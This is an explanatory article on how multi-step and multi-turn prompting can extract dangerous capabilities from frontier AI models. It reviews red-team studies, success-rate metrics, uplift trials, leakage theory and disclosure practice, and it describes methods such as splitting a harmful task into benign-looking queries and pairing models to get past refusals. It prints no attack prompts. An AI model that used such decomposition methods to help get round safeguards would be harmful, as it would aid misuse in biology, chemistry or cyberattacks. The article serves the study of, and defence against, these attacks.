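# Multi-step prompting to elicit dangerous capabilities from frontier AI models

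## Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and outside testing

Multi-step prompting means using several connected requests, in one or more conversations, to obtain from an AI model what a single request would not. Safeguards often check one request at a time, so a model may refuse to give a complete harmful procedure but answer a series of smaller, individually ordinary questions whose answers together provide much of the same information. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, lists splitting a task into steps among the known ways to get past current safeguards. The subject became widely known in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended its new model Claude Fable 5 after a report by Amazon researchers and an order from the US government.

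### What counts as dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability that could materially help someone cause serious harm, mainly in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. The concern applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Their developers largely decide for themselves which abilities count as dangerous, and they set these out in published safety frameworks. Twelve companies issued or updated such frameworks in 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that most of these cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber abilities and advanced autonomous behaviour.

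A framework typically sets a threshold and commits the company to act once a model reaches it. As of early 2026, OpenAI's framework had a "High" tier for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", which called for extra safeguards. A higher "Critical" tier covered models that could open entirely new pathways, and OpenAI undertook to halt development at that tier until it had stronger protections. Nobody has a test that clearly shows whether a model has reached such a threshold. Several companies put heavier safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon, which is a weaker finding than observing such help.

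Much of the knowledge at issue is also dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, programmers and attackers both look for flaws in software, whether to repair or exploit them. A question about the weak points in a country's defences against disease could come from a health official or from someone planning an attack. The wording of a single question seldom reveals the asker's purpose, so a safeguard that checks only the question has little evidence of whether the request is legitimate.

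### The layers of protection

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse. Developers combine several so that if a request gets past one, another may still stop it. This is usually called defence in depth.

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. This is done partly by rewarding answers that human raters approve of and partly by building attacks and training the model to withstand them. The second method is limited because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, so a new kind of attack tends to work until someone notices it.

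Classifiers are smaller AI systems that scan a model's incoming requests or its answers and block the ones they score as harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets the blocking threshold low enough to stop many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. When a classifier misjudges a request, that request usually falls within the margin and is not close to dangerous. The margin also means that ordinary users have some reasonable requests refused, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

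Companies also analyse patterns of use after the fact and close accounts that show signs of abuse. This monitoring can cover a user's whole history of requests, which a check on single requests cannot, but by then the user already has the answers.

Limits on access are the outermost layer of protection. A developer can verify who its customers are, or give a less restricted model only to organisations it has vetted. Anthropic did the latter with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards. Governments can also limit access through export controls, which are legal limits on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, including those living in the exporting country.

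Stacking safeguards makes it less likely that an attack will get past all of them. If three independent layers each missed one attack in ten, together they would miss one in a thousand. Multi-step prompting weakens the assumption of independence, because a question that seems harmless enough to get past the model's own training will often get past the classifier for the same reason. The outer layers also exist only where the developer runs the model on its own servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can run it without a classifier or monitoring.

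A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and some jailbreaks unlock much more than others. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only into the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of prohibited requests, so the attacker does not have to start again for each one.

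### Elicitation, red teams and attack success rates

A model's response to a first request is a poor guide to what it can do. Testers try to uncover its other capabilities through elicitation, for instance by giving it tools or spending longer on the wording of a task. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks a capability or that testers did too little to elicit it. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outside testers elicited greater cyber capabilities from some models than pre-release tests had measured.

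Much of this work is done by red teams, people who attack a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. Unlike a benchmark, which uses the same fixed questions for every model, a red team can adapt to the model it is testing and follow up whatever looks promising. But the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds they get, and a red team may find nothing even when weaknesses exist.

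The most common metric in these tests is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives a disallowed answer. If testers send 1,000 prohibited requests and the model gives 27 disallowed answers, the rate is 2.7%.

That 2.7% could mean that 27 of the 1,000 requests succeed every time and the other 973 never do, in which case asking again gains an attacker nothing. It could also mean that every request succeeds about once in 37 tries, in which case asking again helps. If tries are independent and have the same chance of success *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At 2.7% a try, 25 tries bring it to about one half. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 1% chance, which grows to roughly 60% over 90 tries. They also put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, older open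 model, 100 times each without changing the wording. Their stricter grader had counted none of the 50 as successful in the baseline test, but it counted half of them when it had 100 answers per request to choose from.

Even this understates what a determined person can do, because the formula assumes that each try is independent, while in a conversation the next question can build on the last answer. Testers therefore distinguish between single-turn tests, which use one request, and multi-turn tests, which use a whole conversation. A low rate on single-turn tests does not imply a low rate on multi-turn tests.

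Readers also can't safely compare one published rate with another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) draws a parallel with medicine, where no one would call a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. Jailbreak studies make similar comparisons, for example when one method gets a single attempt per request and another gets the best of many. A comparison is meaningful only if the two rates estimate comparable quantities and each estimate is accurate.

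### A disallowed answer, a hazardous answer and real uplift

Reports of a successful jailbreak often combine three separate findings: that the model gave a disallowed answer, that the answer was accurate and hazardous, and that it gave someone real help beyond what other tools offer. Each finding needs its own evidence, which is harder to obtain for the stronger claims.

Testers need a grader to establish that an answer was disallowed. The grader may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another AI model, and the choice can decide the result. Nguyen and colleagues tried one type of attack on three small open models, in 150 cases overall. A check that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success found 144 successes, or 96%. A trained classifier found 94, and an AI grader following the instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring method, found 4. The researchers read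 one model's 50 final answers and found that 31 only restated the request. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about false positives, which count failed attacks as successes and so raise the measured success rate. When graders disagree, someone has to label the individual answers independently to establish which grader is right.

StrongREJECT does better than a phrase list because it rates how specific and how convincing an answer is. A refusal scores zero. The grader rates any other answer from 1 to 5 on each quality, then rescales the total to run from 0 to 1. Two ratings of 4 give 0.75, which Nguyen and colleagues count as a success, while two ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5, which they do not. Neither rating measures whether the answer is true.

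When a jailbroken model answers a prohibited question, the answer may often be useless. Dangerous answers are hard to check, so for *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. They then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. To show that a prohibited answer is also hazardous, testers need a specialist who can judge whether it is correct and whether it matters. In cybersecurity, they can sometimes run the code. Law and ethics rule out the direct test in biology, so researchers often use harmless tasks that require similar skills.

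Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. Even an accurate answer gives little uplift if the person would have found it in an hour with a search engine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes uplift as a change in human capability "attributable to AI access". Attributing the change to AI is the hard part because it requires a comparison group.

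In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, noted that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a system to do laboratory work that was otherwise beyond them. Two large trials have since measured uplift in different settings and found very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on written and computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The models by themselves often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were poor at eliciting the models' capabilities. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use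 information.

The other trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to spend eight weeks on laboratory tasks modelled on a virology workflow, with or without AI. Only 4 of 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), against 5 of 76 without (6.6%). Blocked answers do not explain this result, because the models ran without safety classifiers. With so few finishers, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect, and there were hints of one, as the AI group got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

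The advantage may have shrunk at the bench because laboratory work depends on manual skill. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts of the 153-person trial and found another reason, which was that the models frequently gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 give better advice, so the trial's result applies to mid-2025 systems and is weak grounds for reassurance about later ones.

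The choice of comparison matters as much as the size of the trial. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, an AI developer, compared novices using its unreleased model Beam with novices using Kimi K3, a model already available. This design is well suited to measuring how much one more release adds to the existing danger, but poorly suited to measuring how much either model adds to a search engine. The trial had 20 participants, one of them a marked outlier, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but a null result from such a small trial is not enough to support that conclusion.

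Uplift also depends on the user. A lone amateur may gain information but lack the means to act on it, whereas an organised group can pool skills and equipment. A state programme may gain little in relative terms because it already has advanced capabilities, but even a small improvement could have serious effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user, and warns against directly comparing figures from written tests with figures from laboratories. That warning applies to the 4.16 and the 1.4 above.

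### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models first. They have the most access and a clear stake in the results. They also bring in contractors. Third-party evaluators, who do not work for the developer, include university groups, nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio, and other technology companies, some of which sell or build on the models they examine. Outsiders usually have less access to the system, but Bengio and colleagues note that they can find things that insiders miss.

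Governments also test frontier models. The main US body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute. National laboratories such as Los Alamos also contribute. CAISI's British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until the same year. According to Anthropic, as reported by Quartz (2026), the US government, UK AISI and outside organisations spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release and found no universal jailbreak. This is meaningful evidence about universal jailbreaks, but it doesn't rule out narrower ones.

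### Reporting a flaw: the practice in software

A tester who finds a weakness has to decide whom to tell. Software security specialists have worked on this problem for decades, and their usual answer is coordinated disclosure, in which the tester reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after they have had time to act. They favor this approach because publicizing a flaw before a fix exists helps attackers before it helps defenders.

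*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, the oldest organisation coordinating such reports, describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone discovers a flaw and reports it to the vendor, the organisation that makes the product. The vendor checks that the report is accurate, ranks it against other reports, and develops and tests a fix. The flaw and the fix then become public, and users install the fix. If the vendor does not respond, disputes the finding or is one of many affected, a neutral coordinator can step in. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises projects to prepare in advance by setting up a channel for incoming reports, a private place to work on fixes and a list of people who may be told early.

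The period of secrecy is called an embargo. CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely the longer an embargo lasts and the more parties know about the flaw, and that someone else can find the same flaw independently. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is usually a strong reason to publish sooner.

How much to publish about a vulnerability has long been disputed. Some notices only warn that a product has a weakness, while others include a proof of concept, a working example of the attack. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* acknowledges that security specialists disagree sharply about how to disclose vulnerabilities properly.

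AI models fit this scheme in some ways but not others. A company that hosts its own model is both the vendor and the one who installs the fix, so it can change a classifier for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. The proof of concept for a jailbreak may be just text, which any reader can copy and try without knowing how it works.

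## Why a sequence of questions can reveal more than one question, 2023–2025

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers described three reasons why multi-step prompting can work. First, harmless-looking answers can add up to a harmful one. This can happen even if the model judges every request correctly, so training it to judge single requests better would not solve the problem. Second, when a question has both legitimate and harmful uses, the model cannot tell from the question alone which use the asker has in mind. Third, the earlier part of a conversation can change how a model responds to the later part. A longer conversation also gives an attacker more tries, which is a more mundane explanation for some high success rates.

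### Harmless answers can add up

Many safeguards work as filters on individual texts. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes such a filter as a function that returns a text unchanged if the developer permits it, and otherwise returns a permitted text, such as a refusal. A perfect filter of this kind guarantees that every text a user receives is permitted, but it doesn't control what the user can make by combining several of them.

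Glukhov and colleagues expressed the gap as *w* = *S*({*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *eₙ*}), where *w* is a forbidden text, *e*₁ to *eₙ* are pieces that each belong to *P*, the set of permitted texts, and *S* is the way the pieces fit together. A user who knows *S* and can get every piece can assemble *w* even if the filter makes no mistakes. A more accurate filter would not help much, because the danger of one piece depends on the others, which the user may have asked for in separate conversations. Glukhov and colleagues point to a precedent in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where robots that may not harm humans each carry out an innocent-looking part of a poisoning.

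In the same paper, Glukhov and colleagues described a limit to this argument. Every text consists of letters, and a useful model must be allowed to print them, but nobody can extract a secret document by asking for the alphabet, because anyone who knew which letters to request, and in what order, would already have the document. The pieces help only if they contain something the user lacked, and *S* may be the hardest part to obtain. A specialist who already knows *S* is therefore better placed than a novice, although a model may also supply some of the structure. They concluded that the practical risk needs to be assessed case by case.

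A developer could not practically check every combination of permitted answers in advance, because even 1,000 answers can form more than 8 trillion different sets of five. Glukhov and colleagues argued instead for treating the problem as one of computer security, where access controls and user monitoring are standard tools.

### A dual-use question does not show its purpose

Refusal training often teaches a model to estimate the purpose behind a request, then comply if it seems benign and refuse if it seems malicious. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) sent OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same information, one in neutral wording and one that sounded slightly more malicious. The model answered the neutral request in full and refused the other, even though the potential harm of the answer was the same.

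Dividing a task into parts makes malicious intent harder to detect, because each part lacks the context that would have shown the purpose of the whole. A question is evidence of bad intent only if people with bad intent ask it more often than others do, and even then the evidence may be weak. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is malicious and that malicious users are ten times as likely as others to ask a particular question. Only about one in 1,000 people who ask it would be malicious, so a developer who refused them all would turn away roughly 1,000 legitimate users for each malicious one.

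A user's history can be much stronger evidence than a single question. If someone asks four questions of this kind, and each is an independent sign of malice, the chance that the person is malicious rises to about one half. This is the statistical reason to track whole conversations, and developers have since begun to build defences that do so. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that recognising risk that "only becomes clear over time" remains a difficult, long-term challenge, partly because the signals are subtle and scattered.

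Yuan and colleagues proposed a different remedy, safe-completion training, which OpenAI used in GPT-5. It evaluates the answer rather than the asker's purpose. During training, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is *h* × *s*. A clearly unsafe answer has *s* = 0, so the reward is 0 however helpful the answer is. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still get a high reward. The researchers used about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same on openly malicious ones.

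This removes much of the need to guess what a user wants. But several answers that each score 1 can still combine into something forbidden, because *s* scores only one answer at a time. Models also remain sensitive to wording. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test that keeps the task fixed while changing the apparent intent, found that models could still reverse their behaviour after a minor paraphrase. A model can look safe on average across many separate prompts despite such reversals.

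### Earlier turns can change how a model treats later ones

A language model generates each answer from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The company was discussing users in distress, so the weakness can appear even when no one is trying to bypass the safeguards.

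Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied why these jailbreaks work by examining the internal activity of two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They took five conversations that had ended in a prohibited answer and gave the model each final answer with varying amounts of the preceding conversation. They then used a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, to label the activity as closer to harmful or to benign material. As they included more of the earlier conversation, the probe tended to label less of the same answer as harmful.

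The researchers call this a possible explanation, and five conversations with one model family cannot establish more. They also trained the probe only on single-turn examples. It was over 99% accurate on other single-turn examples, but some of the fall could be because it works less well on long conversations.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that safeguards simply wear down as a conversation gets longer. It measured how far a model had drifted from its usual assistant persona at each point in a conversation. The amount of drift depended most on the latest user message and less on how far the model had drifted before. Earlier context can still matter, because people write their latest message in response to it. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because drifting from a persona is different from misjudging harm.

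### Measuring what permitted answers give away

The idea that permitted answers can together reveal protected information has a precedent in data privacy. After organisations published records with the names removed, researchers identified individuals by combining the remaining details with information from elsewhere. Computer scientists responded with differential privacy, which adds noise to published answers and mathematically limits what they reveal about any one person. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) adapted this approach to AI models in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*.

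"Breach by a Thousand Leaks" distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, so each attempt either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants to learn something and is willing to infer it from permitted answers. This second adversary may succeed even if the model never produces a forbidden output, in which case the measured attack success rate would be zero.

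Their measure compares what the adversary believes before and after. Let *q* be the forbidden question, *a\** its correct answer and *h* the record of the questions asked and answers received. Let *p*(*a\**|*q*) be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer at the start, and *p*(*a\**|*h*,*q*) the probability after reading *h*. The leakage is

*p*(*a\**|*h*,*q*) × log₂ [ *p*(*a\**|*h*,*q*) / *p*(*a\**|*q*) ].

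With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. The logarithm measures how many times more likely the correct answer now seems. The factor in front adjusts for the fact that a large relative gain can leave someone almost as ignorant as before. Moving from 10% to 90% confidence is a ninefold increase, as is moving from 0.1% to 0.9%, so both gains equal 3.17 bits before weighting. After weighting, the first counts as 2.85 bits and the second as 0.03.

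A limit on how much each answer reveals can fail to protect a secret from a series of questions. Suppose the secret is one of 1,024 equally likely numbers, so identifying it takes 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and no answer may reveal more than 2 bits. The questioner can divide the remaining numbers into four equal groups and ask which one contains the secret. Each answer reveals exactly 2 bits, so the rule allows it, but five answers are enough to identify the number.

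| Answers received | Numbers still possible | Chance of naming the secret | Bits revealed in total | Leakage after weighting (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 256 | 0.4% | 2 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 64 | 1.6% | 4 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 16 | 6.3% | 6 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 100% | 10 | 10 |

The weighted figure barely moves for the first three answers and then jumps. Scoring each answer by the immediate danger it created would reveal little until the end, although every answer contributed the same 2 bits. Because each answer can concern a different part of the number, the questioner could collect all five in any order and in separate conversations.

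For a general bound, Glukhov and colleagues consider a set *A* of answers that would count as forbidden knowledge. They add up the weighted leakage over every answer in *A*, then average over the replies the model might give. The sum leaves out answers outside *A* because the developer has no reason to mind if the adversary becomes confident of something harmless or false.

Let *ε* be a limit on the expected leakage from a single exchange, which the safeguard must respect for any question and for every adversary the developer has in mind. Let *k* be the number of exchanges and *L*(*k*) the greatest expected leakage from all of them together. The theorem states that

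*L*(*k*) ≤ *kε* + *D*(*k*).

The term *D*(*k*) is the sum, over the second to the *k*-th exchanges, of the leakage associated with each exchange's dependence on earlier ones, given the adversary's initial beliefs. It is zero if the model's answers are fixed or are independent of one another given those beliefs. In the number example, *ε* = 2, *k* = 5 and *D*(*k*) = 0, so the bound is 10 bits, which the questioner reaches. The theorem applies to a safeguard that has no access to earlier exchanges, as happens whenever a user opens a new conversation.

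*L*(*k*) is an upper bound on leakage, and the real amount can be much lower. For example, asking the same question twice may reveal nothing new the second time, but it still doubles *kε*.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, used a related result to work out how many questions an attacker needs. If each answer reveals at most *I* bits, then *N* answers reveal at most *N* × *I*, so finding a 10-bit secret takes at least five answers if each reveals at most 2 bits. They tested seven models on three kinds of task: extracting hidden instructions, recovering text that a model had been trained to forget, and jailbreaking. Attackers who saw only the text of the answer needed about a thousand queries to succeed. They needed about a hundred when they could also see the probabilities behind the model's word choices, and a few dozen when they could see its full reasoning. These results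 give developers a reason to limit both what each response exposes and how many requests a user may make.

Glukhov and colleagues also applied their measure to real models. They used biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and kept only those that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe. A small model asked a larger model behind a filter a series of ordinary-looking questions, and the researchers recorded how the small model's confidence in the right answer changed. In biology, the mean leakage was 0.95 with one small model and 0.59 with another, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for a conventional jailbreak. The difference was statistically significant for both small models in biology and for one of the two in chemistry. The jailbreak also triggered the filter more often.

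This is evidence that answers from a filtered model can be combined usefully in practice. But the experiment used multiple-choice questions, which list the possible answers, so it measures help in recognising a correct answer. Producing an answer without a list is harder, and using it is harder still.

### The cost of limiting leakage

If leakage adds up, a developer can keep the total low by making the limit on each answer very small. To show what this would cost, Glukhov and colleagues describe a safeguard that works partly by chance. With probability *t* the user receives the model's real answer, and otherwise a safe text such as an empty reply. They set

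*t* = min(*ε* / *L*max, 1),

where *L*max is the greatest expected leakage from any single unfiltered answer. If the safe text is useless to an honest user, the model keeps only a fraction *t* of its usefulness on every question that the safeguard covers.

In the number example, suppose the developer wants to limit the total leak over five questions to 2 bits. The limit per answer is then *ε* = 0.4. An unfiltered answer leaks 2 bits, so *t* = 0.2 and the model answers one question in five. If users may ask 100 questions, *t* falls to 0.01, and the model would withhold 99% of answers even from users who never meant to combine them.

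A cleverer safeguard could do better than blanket chance, but a second theorem limits how much better. Under any safeguard that stays within *ε*, an honest user can learn at most *ε* plus two other terms from an answer. The first term grows with the difference between what the honest user and an adversary want to know. The second grows with how far the answer moves an adversary towards permitted conclusions. Someone asking about cookery would therefore lose little, while a vaccine researcher might lose a great deal because the knowledge they need overlaps with what the safeguard has to withhold.

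The theory does not determine what value of *ε* a developer should choose. Calculating *L*max would require knowing what every relevant adversary already believes and examining every question they could ask. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the search is even harder over sets of questions. Even without exact figures, the theory implies that when a safeguard treats all users alike and has no memory, protecting against combined answers makes the model less useful in the same subject. A developer who can tell users apart can set a loose limit for a vetted laboratory and a strict one for an anonymous account, which is the access control that the 2023 paper recommended.

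### Two results from 2024

Experiments published in 2024 showed how much testing only one model or one request could miss. Developers have since replaced the models involved, so the reported rates are weak evidence about current systems.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested pairs of models on tasks that included writing working code with a deliberate security flaw. Across 300 test cases of that task, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither managed more than about 3% alone. On its own, Claude nearly always refused, and Llama usually responded but lacked the skill. Combining them worked without anyone having to get past Claude's safeguards.

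The gain varied considerably with the pairing. Claude 3 Opus paired with the smaller Llama 2 13B reached only 4%. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, rose from about a quarter alone to 31% when paired. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4 graded the code and Claude wrote the test cases, but grading noise is unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%. The result also shows a limit of monitoring whole conversations, because a company's records cover only what users asked its own model.

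The other experiment, described in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), used human testers. Experienced red-teamers working with Scale AI, a data and testing company, attacked four defences built on Llama 3 8B, using an ordinary chat window and 240 prohibited requests from the public benchmark HarmBench. They succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with single-digit attack success rates in automated single-turn tests. On the three defences that allowed a direct comparison, their success rate was about 20 to 65 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks. Almost 92% of their successful attacks took more than one turn.

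The testers also used 43 questions to attack a model whose developers had tried to remove its hazardous biological knowledge. They again did better than the automated attacks, by about 26 points, but found this test harder than any of the HarmBench tests. The researchers suspected that the testers' lack of a technical background in biosecurity held them back. This is consistent with the earlier point about *S*, that it is difficult to assemble pieces without knowing how they fit together.

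The HarmBench result is strong evidence that automated single-turn tests had overstated how robust these defences were. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the human attacks differed from the automated ones in several ways at once: people wrote them, they ran over several turns, and up to three testers could spend 30 minutes each on a single request. Li and colleagues advised caution in comparing the two sets of rates.

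### More turns also mean more tries

If each try has a 3% chance of success (*p*), five independent tries (*k*) have about a 14% chance of at least one success, by the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. So if a single-turn test reports a 3% success rate and a multi-turn test reports 14%, the conversation itself may have added nothing, since five separate attempts would have done as well.

Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much extra attempts can raise success rates in jailbreak tests generally. They revisited a study that had given each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request but had tried the unaltered request only once. When they collected 50 answers to each unaltered request from Llama 2 7B, at least one counted as a success for 83% of requests. The original study's best jailbreak had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The graders were not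 identical, and many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful. Even so, much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage had come from the extra attempts.

Multi-turn tests are open to the same doubt. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a higher success rate may come from better requests, from better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or from "simply a larger search budget". For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that automated multi-turn attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against a defence that had held a range of single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. But the 3.8% came from a different study, and each multi-turn attack had up to ten turns and could backtrack up to ten times.

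The number of attempts allowed can change which method looks better. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on one small model, and the first trailed the second by 32 percentage points. When they changed how many answers and separate searches each method was allowed, the first led by 50 points.

The formula is only a rough guide, because attempts are rarely independent. A person can build on earlier replies in a conversation, but an early refusal can also stay in the context and may make further refusals more likely. Repeated attempts may also lead the developer to close the account.

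Requests also differ in difficulty, so a single value of *p* can mislead. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that for any one jailbreaking prompt, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over many prompts, that chance falls more slowly, because a few prompts rarely succeed. Suppose that half of all requests succeed 6% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 3%, and the success rate after five tries is 13%, close to the 14% that the simple formula gives. After 100 tries it is about 50%, the highest it can go, whereas the simple formula gives 95%. A short test could not distinguish this model from one where every request succeeds 3% of the time.

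Grading errors also accumulate. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of failed answers as successes, 100 independent failures have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the accuracy of the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best of many answers.

Some evidence suggests that an attempt informed by feedback is more effective than a blind one. Kaneko and Baldwin compared attacks that used the model's responses to revise the next request with attacks that kept rewording a request until one version worked, and the rewording attacks needed far more queries. This suggests that the number of attempts is not all that matters, but it does not show how much an ordinary conversation adds, because the attacks used revised requests rather than natural conversations. One of the two adaptive methods also normally needs access to a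 model's internals, which someone using a chat service would not have.

When answers to different questions add up, extra tries alone cannot explain the gain. In the number example, asking the same question five times reveals 2 bits, while asking five different questions reveals 10, and no safeguard fails. Extra tries could explain the results of tests that count disallowed answers, because a long conversation and repeated lucky attempts can produce the same score. To separate the two effects, testers can give two groups the same number of requests, with one group starting a new conversation each time and the other continuing a single conversation. Li and colleagues left a version of this comparison, with human testers restricted to one turn, to future work. Later multi-turn measurements, including Cisco's, need the same check.

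## How test findings reached governments before June 2026

When a tester finds that a model gives dangerous help, the developer is usually the one who can fix the model. A government may also need to know, for example so it can warn the operators of systems at risk or consider limiting who may use the model. Between July 2023 and May 2026, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and California created ways for officials to receive such findings. Most relied on the companies' consent, and the US federal duty to report red-team results lasted less than 15 months.

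### Promises and a short-lived duty, 2023–2025

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks with governments, and to make it easier for outsiders to report weaknesses. The commitments had no legal force and did not require companies to send officials any particular test result. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists UK AISI, CAISI and METR among the organisations that have since tested the company's models.

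Three months later President Biden made part of this compulsory. Section 4.2 of his *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The term covered broadly trained models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. A model met the definition even if safeguards kept users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

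Companies had to tell the government the results of their red-team tests, what they had done to reduce the risks, their training plans, and how they protected the model's parameters from theft. Until NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, wrote guidance on red-teaming, the results had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim duty covered only tests that a company had chosen to run.

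Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 4.2 detailed what companies had to report, but not how the government should respond if a report revealed a serious danger.

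President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). In the *2025 AI Action Plan*, his administration objected that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". After the revocation, federal testing depended on voluntary agreements with companies.

### Testing by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two US agreements in August 2024, before the executive order was revoked. Each was a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their release. It planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements let officials test the models themselves,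 whereas under the executive order they read the results of each company's own tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute had been assessing models since 2023, also on a voluntary basis. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the defence think tank RUSI, says the institute assessed 30 models over two years. The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says this work is meant to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems.

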